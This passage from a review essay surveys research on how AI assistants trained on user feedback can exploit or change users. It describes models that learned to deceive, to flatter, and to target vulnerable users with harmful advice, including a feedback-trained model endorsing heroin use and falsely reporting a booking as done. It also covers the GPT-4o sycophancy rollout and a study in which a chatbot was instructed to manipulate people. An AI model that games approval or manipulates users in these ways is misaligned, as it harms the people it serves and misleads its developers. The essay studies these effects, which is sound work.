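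Requiring reflective endorsement would still let the feed convert Bob, because he is delighted once converted, so it has the same weakness as the final objective. Requiring inner coherence might also allow the conversion, since a wholehearted conspiracy theorist may feel less conflict than a doubter. A tight limit on influence would prevent the conversion, but it would fail the gambler who wants to quit, as the penalty on preference shifts did. Kanwal and Tran accept that a baseline of no intervention is wrong for addiction, and that some such cases call for more influence.

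Epistemic integrity does better. If the conspiracy theories are false, it forbids the feed from spreading them, however much Bob comes to enjoy them. It also separates Bob from Diana, who acquires no false belief by getting off the couch, which no objective based on their identical rewards could do. This suggests that some objectionable influence is easier to identify by its effect on people's beliefs than by its effect on their wants. But somebody still has to decide which beliefs are false, and Kanwal and Tran say this calls for caution where evidence is limited. Epistemic integrity also gives no guidance about tastes that don't rest on a factual error, such as a love of opera.

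Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, concentrate on lock-in. The three researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, model a user with values V and a personal assistant with a picture M of those values. Social conditions also change, and E stands for the values that would serve the user best under current conditions. At each step:

- M moves a fraction λ of the way towards V, as the assistant learns about the user.
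- V moves by α × (M − V), as the assistant pulls the user back towards its picture of them.
- V also moves by w × (E − V), as the user learns from experience.

The full simulation adds friends' influence and random exploration. Without those, if E drifts at a constant speed v, the user ends up behind it by

lag = v × (α + λ) / (λ × w)

The simulation's default settings are λ = 0.1, w = 0.05 and a drift of v = 0.002 per step. With these values, the formula gives a lag of 0.04 if the assistant exerts no pull, 0.08 at the default pull of α = 0.1, and 0.24 at α = 0.5. The distance between the user and the assistant's picture of them is v/λ, or 0.02, in all three cases. The assistant therefore seems equally well matched to its user no matter how far both have fallen behind, which Tomašev and colleagues call a trust trap. When they simulated a sudden, extreme change in conditions, users under a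 pull of 0.1 adapted quickly, while users under a pull of 0.5 remained stuck and kept relying on the assistant.

They prove that a stronger pull always increases the total error under steady drift. This follows fairly directly from their model, in which an assistant can pull people only towards their own past. The model can't represent a feed that gives Bob new preferences, and it isn't evidence that real assistants hold people back. But it shows why users' satisfaction with an assistant's picture of them would be a poor test for lock-in.

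Their remedy is to weaken the pull when the user is far from E and to have the assistant update its picture faster. Both require knowing E, which has the same role as θ* in the privileged objective. If the people around Bob took up conspiracy theories and society rewarded belief in them, E would move that way too, and Bob's resistance would count as a failure to adapt under the model. Tomašev and colleagues say that they make no ethical prescriptions and that resisting social change can be morally necessary.

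Neither proposal avoids the choice that Carroll and colleagues describe, between a system that does very little and one whose designers decide which influence is acceptable. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that once preferences can change, somebody still has to judge which changes are improvements. Their constraints at least make those judgements explicit enough for outsiders to dispute. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic that acceptable compromises exist, because people manage to help friends whose wishes change without a theory of whose wishes count. However, friends don't usually learn how to help from millions of ratings by the people they influence, as a system trained on user feedback can.

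## Assistants trained on thumbs-up feedback

Bob and his ratings are hypothetical. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a real language model trained on the approval of simulated users would learn to get good ratings by harming those users.

### Training on simulated approval

The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that had already gone through safety training. A second language model played the users. Each round of training had four steps:

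1. The assistant held thousands of short conversations, each with a different opening.
2. The model playing the user rated every reply from 1 to 10 from that user's point of view.
3. The researchers marked the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth thumbs-down, and set the rest aside.
4. Training made the thumbs-up replies more likely and the thumbs-down replies less likely, and the updated assistant started the next round.

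The model playing the user gives each of the ten ratings a probability, and a reply's score is the weighted average:

score = Σ k × P(k)

A reply's score is the average of its possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities, so a reply with a 50% chance of an 8 and a 50% chance of a 9 scores 8.5. Out of 1,600 conversations, 100 would get a thumbs-up, 100 would get a thumbs-down, and the other 1,400 would not be used in the update. The training method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, suits this data because it needs only single replies marked good or bad, whereas standard RLHF compares two answers to the same prompt.

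The researchers ran this loop in four settings.

| Setting | What earned approval | What the assistant learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for an urge the user described, such as drinking, gambling or violence | Encourage the urge and leave out its dangers |
| Booking | News of a successful booking, although the booking tool always failed | Claim success, ignore the error, or talk the user out of booking |
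| Advice | The user's good mood after doing something risky | Play down the risks so that an undecided user went ahead |
| Politics | Agreement with the user's apparent views | Agree with even the most extreme views |

Before this training, the assistant almost always behaved well, except in some conversations about risky decisions, though it already tended to agree with users' politics. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme. In therapy conversations on the most dangerous subjects, the share of replies that another language model judged harmful rose to 100% for users who rewarded such replies. When a chef who had survived an overdose asked about taking heroin before a critic's visit, the trained assistant called it a great idea. The safeguards the researchers tried during training were only partly effective.

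The settings are artificial in ways that make these results more likely. Real booking tools usually work, and risky decisions don't reliably put people in a good mood. Williams and colleagues aimed to show that such behaviour can emerge, and they say that measuring how often it does would require experiments in real use. They also note that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm come from some of the few platforms publicly known to train on user feedback. This evidence is suggestive but weak, because there are very few cases and companion apps may attract more vulnerable people.

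### The 2% who rewarded harm

At first, every simulated user rewarded harmful replies. This is plausible for the booking setting, where nobody can see that the tool has failed, but not for therapy, where many people would prefer honest help. The researchers therefore mixed users who rewarded harmful replies with users who preferred honest help. The assistant could read notes that described some users as easily led by the chatbot and others as independent.

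Even when only 2% of users rewarded harmful replies, the assistant learned to give such replies to those users and behaved well with the rest. In one test, a restaurant owner wrote that he kept shouting at his staff and had snapped at his wife. The assistant helped him explore the causes of his anger when the notes about him described him as willing to do so, but when they described him as susceptible to suggestion, it blamed his staff and family for being weak and told him to shout more.

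Some invented ratings show why this pays.

| | Honest reply | Harmful reply |
|---|---|---|
| User who rewards harm | 4 | 9 |
| Any other user | 8 | 2 |

If p is the probability that the user rewards harm, the harmful reply has the higher expected rating when

9p + 2(1 − p) > 4p + 8(1 − p)

which means when p is above about 55%. Without any information about the user, p is 2% and the honest reply wins easily. Now suppose that a certain phrase appears in the notes of 95% of the users who reward harm and 1% of the others. For someone with that phrase in their notes,

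p = (0.02 × 0.95) / (0.02 × 0.95 + 0.98 × 0.01) ≈ 66%

so the harmful reply wins. The assistant needs a cue that separates the two groups, and almost any cue will do. In a further experiment, users who rewarded harm had a fondness for red in their notes and the others had a fondness for blue. The assistant learned to target the first group faster than it had with the notes about being easily led.

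The assistant could also tell from the conversation alone which users to target. When half the users rewarded harmful behavior and all users opened the conversation in the same way, it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with the users who rewarded harm and in 20% of conversations with the others, who would have rated honest help more highly.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs*, a post about the study on the forum LessWrong, the researchers suggest that the number of such users matters more than their share. A language model can learn about Paris even if far less than 5% of its training data is about Paris. By the same reasoning, a company with hundreds of millions of users would have plenty of examples from a very small minority. This is plausible, but the experiments varied the share of such users and did not test samples that large.

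Harm to so few people is hard to detect in general tests. The version trained with 2% of such users scored slightly lower than the original model on a standard measure of sycophancy (0.13 versus 0.14) and on toxicity (0.10 versus 0.12). Training on paid annotators carries less of this risk, because the model usually has no information about the annotator who will rate it and can only learn tricks that work on annotators in general.

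### Exploiting a preference and changing one

The assistant's ratings could rise without any change in the therapy users. Although they were easily led according to their notes, they already approved of every reply that supported what they were leaning towards, and no others. Most conversations in this setting ended after a single reply, so training could not reward the assistant for influencing what a user would want later. Williams and colleagues call the behaviour "feedback gaming" and reserve "tampering" for deeper and more lasting influence, such as changing someone's preferences or values. They accept that the behaviour can also be described mathematically as a change in the user.

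The advice setting comes closer to a preference change. An undecided transplant patient skips a dose of medication, enjoys feeling free of it, and rates the assistant's next reply more highly. This meets Carroll and colleagues' definition of an influence incentive, because changing the user's state of mind raises the assistant's score. But the researchers built the enjoyment into the simulation. The assistant also influenced the user largely by leaving out the risks, so it may have changed the user's beliefs but not their preferences.

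Harm is easier to judge when an assistant exploits a user without changing their preferences. Opera lovers and new parents are difficult cases because the earlier self and the later self judge by different standards. But a smoker who craves a cigarette, and wants even more to quit, has the same preferences before and after an assistant recommends smoking. The advice leaves the smoker worse off by those preferences, so there is no need to choose between the earlier and later self.

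It also means that penalising preference shifts would not help. Carroll and colleagues' penalty depends on a gap between the user's current preferences and either their initial ones or those they would have had under a random feed. If the smoker's preferences haven't changed, and wouldn't have changed under a random feed, the penalty is zero. If the company then measures current preferences by thumbs-up ratings, it mistakes approval of the advice for what users want overall, and the assistant goes on recommending cigarettes to people who approve.

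The two processes can occur together, and a company could separate them by splitting the rise in approval between an old version of an assistant and a new one:

total rise = (new replies, old preferences) − (old replies, old preferences) + (new replies, new preferences) − (new replies, old preferences)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that approval rises from 60% to 72% over six months. If people who have never used the new version approve of 70% of its replies, then 10 points of the rise come from the new version better suiting tastes that users already had, and 2 points come from users growing fonder of its style. The 10 points could reflect better answers or flattery, so somebody would still have to read the replies to tell which. The comparison works only if the newcomers resemble the regular users in other respects, which random assignment would ensure.

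Experiments with a longer horizon might have shown more preference change. Williams and colleagues tried conversations of up to ten steps, but training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not clearly increase. They attribute this to their weak training method and expect better methods to make manipulation more effective. For now, their results support the worry about exploitation much more than the worry about long-term changes in what people want.

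The study is also relevant to whether a system can manipulate people without intending to. When the researchers let the trained models write out their reasoning before answering, the models occasionally wrote openly about exploiting a user's weaknesses. Far more often, they wrote that the harmful advice was good for the user. One model was told that thousands of doctors were certain a user would die from taking methamphetamine, and still wrote that the drug was in the user's interest. Most of these replies would count as manipulation under an account based on carelessness, such as Klenk's, but not under one that requires a plan to mislead.

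### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out a new version of GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, to real users. The update flattered people, and OpenAI says it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced negative emotions.

The update combined several changes, including newer data, better use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI assessed it separately. The company says that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs ratings probably made the sycophancy worse because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

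A small change in weights can have this effect. In an invented example, the main signal scores a frank answer 8 and a flattering one 6, while the signal based on thumbs ratings scores them 5 and 9.

| Weight on main signal / thumbs signal | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 / 0.2 | 7.4 | 6.6 |
| 0.6 / 0.4 | 6.8 | 7.2 |

Each signal still scores both answers as it did before, but the flattering answer now gets more reward. Meta found a similar trade-off in an experiment with real users, where giving heart reactions more weight made the assistant less helpful.

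OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. The explanation doesn't compare the update with an otherwise identical version without the thumbs signal, so the incident can't show how much of the sycophancy came from user feedback. OpenAI also saw memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so in general.

The tests before launch failed because they measured much the same thing that the new signal had trained the model to raise, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to check training with user satisfaction. OpenAI ran an A/B test, in which a small group of users tried the new version, and the results suggested that they liked it. Such tests look at thumbs ratings, which of two answers people prefer, and how much they use the product. A model that had learned to win approval through flattery would be expected to do well on these measures.

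The automated evaluations of behaviour also looked good, but none of those required for launch measured sycophancy. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt the model was slightly off. Nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy in particular, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI chose the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions and launched the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

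On Sunday 27 April the company changed the model's standing instructions, which reduced much of the problem that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

People probably didn't develop a preference for flattery in those few days. The users in the A/B test seem to have liked the new version from the start, which suggests they already had this preference. The thumbs ratings used in training came from people who had been talking to ChatGPT, so earlier versions may have helped form the preference, but OpenAI's account contains no evidence either way.

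An assistant can cause lasting damage without permanently changing what a user wants. Someone who sends an angry resignation letter because an assistant encouraged them may regret it the next day, when they want the same things they wanted before. OpenAI did not report how many people acted on such replies. The incident is good evidence that user approval can mislead a company, but it is almost no evidence about whether the update changed what users wanted.

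### Disempowerment in conversations with Claude

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined conversations in which people may have been misled or may have given up their own judgement. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude. The team analysed 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, using language models to classify each one so that nobody had to read users' messages.

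They define a person as situationally disempowered to the extent that

- their beliefs about reality are inaccurate,
- their value judgements are not true to their own values, or
- their actions don't fit their values.

A conversation has "disempowerment potential" if it could move the person in one of these directions. The researchers measured potential because a transcript rarely shows what someone's values are or what they did afterwards. In conversations with moderate or severe potential, they also looked for signs of actual disempowerment, such as a user acting on a false belief or expressing regret.

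| Type of distortion | A severe case | Share of conversations with severe potential | Share with signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | The assistant confirms a delusion or invents information | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgement | The user systematically leaves moral judgements to the assistant | between 0.01% and 0.1% | none found |
| Action | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life | between 0.01% and 0.1% | 0.018% |

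The percentages in the last column amount to about 720 conversations for reality and 270 for action. At 100 million conversations a day, a rate of 0.076% would mean 76,000 a day with severe potential for distorting reality. Moderate or severe potential of any type appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those about health, and under 1% of those about software.

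These rates are estimates. The classifier's rating fell within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels, so an error of one level could confuse a moderate case with a severe one. The first screening step also missed about a tenth of the relevant conversations. People may act on bad advice and never return to the chat to say so, so Sharma and colleagues regard their figures for realised harm as a likely lower bound.

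These conversations look more like the therapy simulation than like Bob's conversion. The assistant distorted reality mainly by validating what users already suspected, and rarely by making things up. Some users already feared that relatives or colleagues were spying on them, asked whether they were crazy, and took each confirmation as proof. Others asked the assistant for moral verdicts on a partner, or for the exact words of a message and when to send it.

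But the beliefs sometimes changed. In most of the conversations that could distort reality, the potential for distortion grew over the exchange as users built further claims on earlier confirmations. This suggests that exploiting a wish for validation can change what a person believes, though it is less clear whether it changes their values. Sharma and colleagues use "values" only for deep principles that guide someone across many situations. They also saw each conversation in isolation, so their study could not have followed a slow change in a person's values or in their taste for a particular kind of answer.

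### Higher ratings for flagged conversations

Sharma and colleagues also analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users rated between late 2024 and late 2025. For each of the three types of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe potential for it had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. A company that trained directly on these ratings could reward the replies that put people at risk.

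When there were signs that the distortion had happened, users who had adopted false beliefs still gave more thumbs-up ratings than average, but ratings were well below average where an assistant had distorted someone's value judgements or actions. Part of this difference comes from the method, since regret often identified the second group, and people who regret a conversation tend to rate it badly. Still, the users with most reason to complain about a false belief were the least likely to do so, because they still held it. Some users who sent a message written by Claude told it afterwards that they should have trusted their own intuition. They could recognise the harm because their values had not changed.

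The comparison doesn't show that disempowering replies caused the higher ratings. People rated whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. Users who leave ratings also differ from those who don't. The topic doesn't seem to explain the difference, since the pattern was similar across topics. The researchers add that people may strongly want to defer to someone else, which is not always a mistake.

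Moderate and severe cases also became more common in the rated conversations during 2025, with a sharp rise around June, roughly after the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 in May. Sharma and colleagues do not attribute the increase to the new models, because it was gradual and users may have become more willing to confide in Claude. As models improved, fewer people may also have left ratings to complain about simple failures, which would make personal conversations a larger share of those rated.

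The researchers separately tested whether training at Anthropic would pass the users' bias on to the model. Developers there use a preference model, also called a reward model, and the researchers tested one trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts likely to draw out disempowering replies, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each 32 times, and used the preference model to select the best of N answers. Raising N simulates stronger training. If the preference model had favoured disempowering replies, those replies would have become more common as N rose.

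The share of such replies hardly changed. The preference model gave them little reward but did not discourage them either. This is more reassuring than the raw thumbs ratings would suggest, though the prompts were artificial and the classifier that judged the replies was inconsistent. According to Sharma and colleagues, developers now often train on material generated from written principles as well, but human feedback remains central. The danger therefore depends on how a company uses thumbs ratings, and a high rating in a log does not prove that training rewarded the reply.

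### When users choose different models

The cases so far involve one assistant and its users, but people also choose between assistants, and each company may then train on feedback from the people who chose its product. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) describes a possible "centrifugal alignment spiral" in which political groups choose different models, training on their feedback makes the models more different, and those differences make the next choice more political.

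The first step has some experimental support. In an earlier study that the researchers draw on, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude, even when participants earned money for accurate answers. About 71% of participants returned to a model they had previously preferred.

To test the second step, Törnberg and colleagues made two copies of a model and trained them on synthetic feedback based on American opinion surveys. One copy's audience was 90% Democrats and 10% Republicans, and the other's was the reverse. They then asked both copies 160 new questions on which the parties differ widely.

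| Model | Questions on which the two copies chose different answers |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 40.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 20.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 12.1% |

Training is partly random, so two copies might differ somewhat even with identical feedback, and the experiment had no such pair for comparison. The direction of the differences is better evidence. In all five runs for each model, the copy with the mostly Democratic audience gave answers that were more popular with Democrats on average. If the direction were random, each model would have a 1 in 32 chance of showing this result in all five runs.

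The researchers chose the 90/10 split as a stress test, not as an estimate of today's audiences. The result also depended heavily on how strongly they trained the models. With gentler training, the Qwen copies differed on only 3.1% of the questions and the Mistral copies on 3.8%. A simulation that combined users' choices with repeated training did produce the full spiral, but real companies can filter or balance their feedback. The study doesn't show that commercial models are diverging in this way.

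The models can diverge without anyone's preferences changing. The synthetic audiences had fixed opinions, and in a smaller experiment the gap between two copies grew from 20.6% to 32.9% of questions only because more simulated users rated the same material. A measure of induced preference shift would therefore be zero, and each user might be pleased with the answers. Any harm would be to something people share, such as a common basis for political argument. The models could still change people's opinions later, much as X's feed seems to have done by altering what people saw, but Törnberg and colleagues' training experiments did not involve human readers.

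Pooling feedback from both audiences nearly removed the gap. In a single series of runs on a small Qwen model, the copies differed on 31.9% of questions when each learned only from its own audience, on 16.9% when half the feedback came from the general population, and on 3.8% when all of it did.

Pooling is less effective if the model has information about who is asking. In another exploratory test, the researchers trained single models on balanced feedback that stated each user's party. Mistral learned to give Democrats and Republicans different answers to roughly a fifth of new questions, while Qwen did so for only 3 to 4%. An assistant that remembers its users could therefore learn from everyone's feedback and still give each side the answers it prefers. Williams and colleagues' model similarly learned which version of Mateo wanted to hear that his family was to blame.

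## A four-week trial of chatbots that seek a relationship

None of the studies of thumbs-up feedback followed real people long enough to see whether an assistant changed what they wanted. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) came closer, with two randomised trials involving 3,534 adults in the UK.

The researchers needed chatbots that differed in friendliness and little else. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers as it processes it. Working with Llama-3.1-70B, an openly available model from Meta, Kirk and colleagues trained one more list, v, on pairs of replies in which one sought a relationship with the user and the other avoided it. They then added a multiple of v partway through the model's processing:

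new internal state = original internal state + λ × v

At λ = 1 the chatbot jokes, expresses emotions, claims to have had personal experiences and discloses more about itself as the conversation goes on. At λ = −1 it is formal and impersonal, and at 0 it behaves as usual. Users would find this manner harder to undo than one set by a written instruction. When simulated users asked for a different manner halfway through a chat, models following written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale, while the altered model shifted by less than 0.25.

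In the main trial, 2,028 people signed up to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five values of λ (−1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1), to emotional topics or debates about UK policy, and to a chatbot with or without memory of earlier chats. In the second trial, 1,506 other people had a single session and answered a follow-up survey about a month later. The main results compare the two warm settings (0.5 and 1) with the two cold ones (−1 and −0.5).

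### Liking and wanting

Liking is how pleasant an experience is, and wanting is the drive to repeat it. The two usually go together, but a smoker can crave cigarettes that they barely enjoy. The extreme case is Parfit's imagined drug, which users crave even though it gives them no pleasure.

To measure liking, Kirk and colleagues asked people after every conversation how engaging and likeable the chatbot was. Their main measure of wanting was a weekly question about whether people felt sad that the week's conversations had finished. Before and after the trial, they also asked how likely people were to seek companionship from AI in future.

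| Outcome (0 to 100 unless stated) | Warm chatbots compared with cold ones | Over the four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot is | +7.4 | The lead shrinks from 11 points to 4 |
| Sadness when the week's conversations end | +6.0 | Rises in every group, faster with warm chatbots |
| Feeling understood and connected | +10.3 | Falls in every group, faster with warm chatbots |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship | +5.8 | Measured only before and after |
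| How helpful the chatbot is | +0.2 (not significant) | No significant change in the gap |
| Emotional health | 0.00 standard deviations | Measured only before and after |
| Social health | +0.04 standard deviations (not significant) | Measured only before and after |

Liking for the warm chatbots fell only slightly, by 0.17 points a session, or about 3 points in all. Slightly more than half of the narrowing in the gap between warm and cold chatbots came from rising ratings of the cold ones. The warm chatbots were still more engaging at the end of the trial. If both trends had continued at the same rate, the ratings would have met about 12 sessions later.

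The evidence on wanting is mixed. Sadness rose mostly in the final week, when participants were about to lose both their chatbot and a paid study that 93% said they had enjoyed. Random assignment keeps the end of the study from biasing the comparison between warm and cold chatbots, but the difference in how fast sadness grew was barely statistically significant. Sadness at parting is also an indirect measure of wanting to return. The researchers paid people to talk every weekday, so the trial cannot show how often they would have come back unpaid.

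One test did measure behaviour. At the end of the trial, participants could leave at once or spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% said goodbye. Rates were highest at λ = 0.5 but were also raised at the coldest setting, so warm and cold chatbots did not differ significantly overall.

The change in intentions is better evidence that wanting grew. The estimate adjusts for what people said before the trial, and its 95% interval runs from 3.2 to 8.5 points. A single session made no significant difference to intentions a month later. The researchers asked the single-session group about intentions only then, so an early effect may have faded or never existed. They did not follow up the four-week group after the trial, so it is unknown how long its new intentions lasted.

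Attachment and future demand were strongest at λ = 0.5, and the warmest setting put some people off. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 commercial and open models for friendliness and estimated that the typical 2025 release corresponded to λ = 0.28. The mild friendliness that produced the most attachment is therefore not far from what companies already sell.

Talking to a warm chatbot improved people's mood by 2.5 points more than talking to a cold one, although the benefit shrank over the month. The benefit did not appear in questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness and general wellbeing. The 95% interval for the effect of warmth on emotional health runs from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations, which rules out all but a tiny benefit or harm.

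The comparison group also talked to a chatbot, so this result doesn't show that talking to one is useless. After a month, people who discussed policy had slightly better emotional health than people who had only a single session, but people who discussed their feelings did not. The researchers suggest that emotional conversations may have kept people from doing something more useful. But they did not randomly assign people between the two trials, so the comparison between them is weak.

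The averages also hide differences between people. Kirk and colleagues sorted participants by whether their liking and wanting had gone up or down. Both rose for 45%, while 23% came to want the chatbot more but like it less, a pattern the researchers call a signal of dependency. For every 23 people given a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, about one more showed this pattern. The figure was about one more in every 11 when warm chatbots discussing feelings were compared with cold ones discussing policy. The sorting uses only the direction of each trend, so a one-point drop in liking counts the same as a much larger one.

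### A change that both selves could regret

Whether acquiring a love of opera counts as a harm depends on whether the earlier or the later self judges it. That choice may not matter when someone comes to want something more while liking it less. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone spends an hour each evening with a chatbot, which they enjoy at 7 out of 10, instead of watching television, which they enjoy at 5. Three months later they enjoy the chatbot at 4 and would still enjoy television at 5, but they feel drawn to the chatbot every evening and are as lonely as before. Both the earlier and the later self want fun and company, and the person now has less fun than television would give them and no more company than before.

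By most theories of welfare, this person is worse off, because they have less pleasure and no gain in health or friendship to make up for it. The exception is a theory that adds up satisfied desires, which also implies that taking Parfit's drug makes a person better off.

The participants in the trial had not reached that point. Those with warm chatbots still enjoyed their conversations more than those with cold ones, so on a hedonist view they were slightly better off. The trial found the two trends that the argument depends on, but it was too short to show whether they eventually leave people worse off.

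A more general objection is that wanting without liking is often reasonable. A runner may enjoy cold mornings less in the second month than in the first but be more determined to go out. They have good reason to keep running because it improves their health. This example suggests adding the condition that the activity brings no other benefit. The chatbots seem to meet this condition, since warmth made them no more helpful and left users' emotional and social health unchanged.

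That condition is harder to apply to studying. Four weeks into learning Arabic, the novelty has gone and a wellbeing questionnaire would probably show no benefit, because the benefit is being able to read Arabic in three years' time. A null result on wellbeing therefore counts against an activity only if the activity is meant to improve wellbeing. It is fair to assume this about companionship, since a month of friendly conversation that leaves people just as lonely has failed at its purpose. But a wellbeing questionnaire would be a poor test of a chatbot that teaches Arabic in a friendly way.

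Grief is the most difficult case, because it may bring neither pleasure nor benefit. A widow may long for her husband, visit his grave every week and come home sad, yet few people would think her better off if a pill removed the longing. Her longing is a fitting response to losing someone who mattered. The trial's main measure of wanting, sadness at a parting, looks more like grief than a craving for nicotine.

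Kirk and colleagues accept part of this point, noting that in long human relationships the early excitement fades while a healthy attachment deepens. But they reply that participants also came to feel less understood by the chatbot, so attachment grew even as one of the usual reasons for it weakened. This reply is reasonable but doesn't settle the matter, because participants in every group came to feel less understood, and those with warm chatbots still felt much better understood than the others.

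Whether the attachment is fitting depends largely on what a chatbot is. Someone who thinks it has feelings has more reason to miss it than someone who thinks of it as a tool. But a month with a warm chatbot raised people's belief that AI is actually conscious by 4.9 points and moved their view of the chatbot 14.5 points towards "friend". The exposure that created the attachment therefore also made people more likely to accept a justification for it.

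Wanting without liking is therefore a reason to investigate a preference change, but it doesn't by itself show that the change is bad. It would help to ask people whether they would get rid of the want if they could. Most runners, students and mourners would presumably keep theirs. Kirk and colleagues don't report an answer to that question.

### Advice that takes the user's side

Other trials found that assistants can change people within minutes, though mostly by changing their beliefs. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first tested 11 leading models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged all these writers to be in the wrong, but the models took the writer's side in 51% of cases on average.

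The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being in one of these disputes and read a reply that approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 people spent eight turns discussing a conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic chatbot.

In the live chats, the sycophantic chatbot left people 1.03 points more convinced that they were in the right on a seven-point scale (95% interval 0.81 to 1.26). Their willingness to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship was 0.49 points lower (0.22 to 0.75), or about 10%. In the imagined disputes, this willingness was 28% and 21% lower. Telling participants that the reply came from an AI instead of a person did not weaken the effect.

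Cheng and colleagues had no neutral chatbot for comparison, so some of the gap may exist because the critical replies made people more contrite. They also measured everything after a single interaction and did not check whether the effect lasted.

A person who decides they did nothing wrong can refuse to apologise and still value the friendship as much as before, so the refusal is weak evidence of a changed preference. It also isn't clear that every missing apology was owed, because nobody independently judged who was at fault in the live conflicts. Where one was owed, part of the harm falls on the other person in the dispute, and a measure of the user's own welfare would leave that part out.

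### Writing with an opinionated assistant

An assistant can also influence opinions without giving advice. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote unaided, while others saw suggested continuations from a version of GPT-3 that the researchers had set up to argue for one side.

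In a survey later in the same session, 45% of people who wrote with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. The difference is equivalent to 0.22 standard deviations. The critical assistant moved people 0.19 standard deviations the other way. Few people noticed the slant, and even among those whose own view the assistant contradicted, only 30% said its suggestions were unbalanced.

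Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, describes two more experiments by a team that included several of the same researchers, with 2,582 participants. In the first, suggestions in favour of standardised testing moved opinions by nearly half a point on a five-point scale, more than reading the same arguments as a list did. Opinions also shifted among the about 30% of participants who accepted none of the suggested words.

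The second experiment recorded people's opinions weeks in advance to track how each person changed. Participants moved towards the assistant's side on subjects such as the death penalty and fracking, while a control group did not. Warning people about the bias beforehand or explaining it afterwards made no difference. This is awkward for definitions of manipulation that treat secrecy as the main problem, since people were influenced even when they were told about the bias. It is still unclear whether the shifts last for weeks or build up with repeated use.

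### Google DeepMind's manipulation study

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested open conversation, unlike the trials of writing assistants, in which the model influenced people without discussing the subject with them. The 10,101 participants, from the UK, the US and India, first said what they thought of a public policy, how they would split money between two investment funds, or which of two food supplements they preferred. A third of them then read cards with one-sided arguments. The rest talked to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of moving them in a set direction. Its instructions in one version were to use manipulative tactics such as guilt, fear and false urgency, and in the other not to deceive anyone.

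The counts published by Akbulut and colleagues give these shares of people who began on the opposite side and switched:

| Subject | One-sided cards | Chatbot with a hidden goal | Chatbot also told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Investment | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Supplements | 46% | 41% | 55% |

Some behaviour changed as well. Around 61% of people who had talked to either chatbot about investments staked a small bonus on their chosen strategy, compared with 52% of those who had read the cards. On public policy, the chatbots persuaded more people to sign a petition, but not significantly more to donate money.

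The chatbot instructed to use manipulative tactics did so in 30.3% of its replies about policy, compared with 8.8% for the chatbot without those instructions, but the two changed minds about equally often on that subject. Most of their success on policy probably came from ordinary argument and the back-and-forth of a chat. The tactics mattered more for supplements, where people had to trade speed against side effects. That choice is closer to a preference than a forecast of investment returns is.

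The funds and supplements were fictitious, so nobody suffered a real loss. The researchers measured all the outcomes in the same session, so the study doesn't show how long people kept their new views. It also doesn't show that training on user feedback produces manipulation, because the AI was instructed to manipulate people.

### The effect on feedback

A developer who collected ratings from these trials would often have rewarded the behaviour that changed people.

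| Behaviour | Feedback the developer would see | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Seeking a relationship | Engagement rating after the first session (0 to 100) | +11 |
| Sycophantic advice in live chats | Rating of quality (seven-point scale) | +0.46 |
| Sycophantic advice in live chats | Intention to use the chatbot again (seven-point scale) | +0.61 |
| Manipulation about supplements | Rating of helpfulness (1 to 5) | +0.45 |
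| Manipulation about investments | Rating of helpfulness (1 to 5) | +0.16 |
| Manipulation about policy | Rating of helpfulness (1 to 5) | −0.01 |

The DeepMind figures compare the chatbot instructed to manipulate with the one given only a hidden goal. People rated the manipulative chatbot slightly less balanced on policy (3.5 against 3.7) but just as helpful. A company training on helpfulness ratings would therefore have had no signal to remove the manipulation, and would have reinforced it on supplements and investments.

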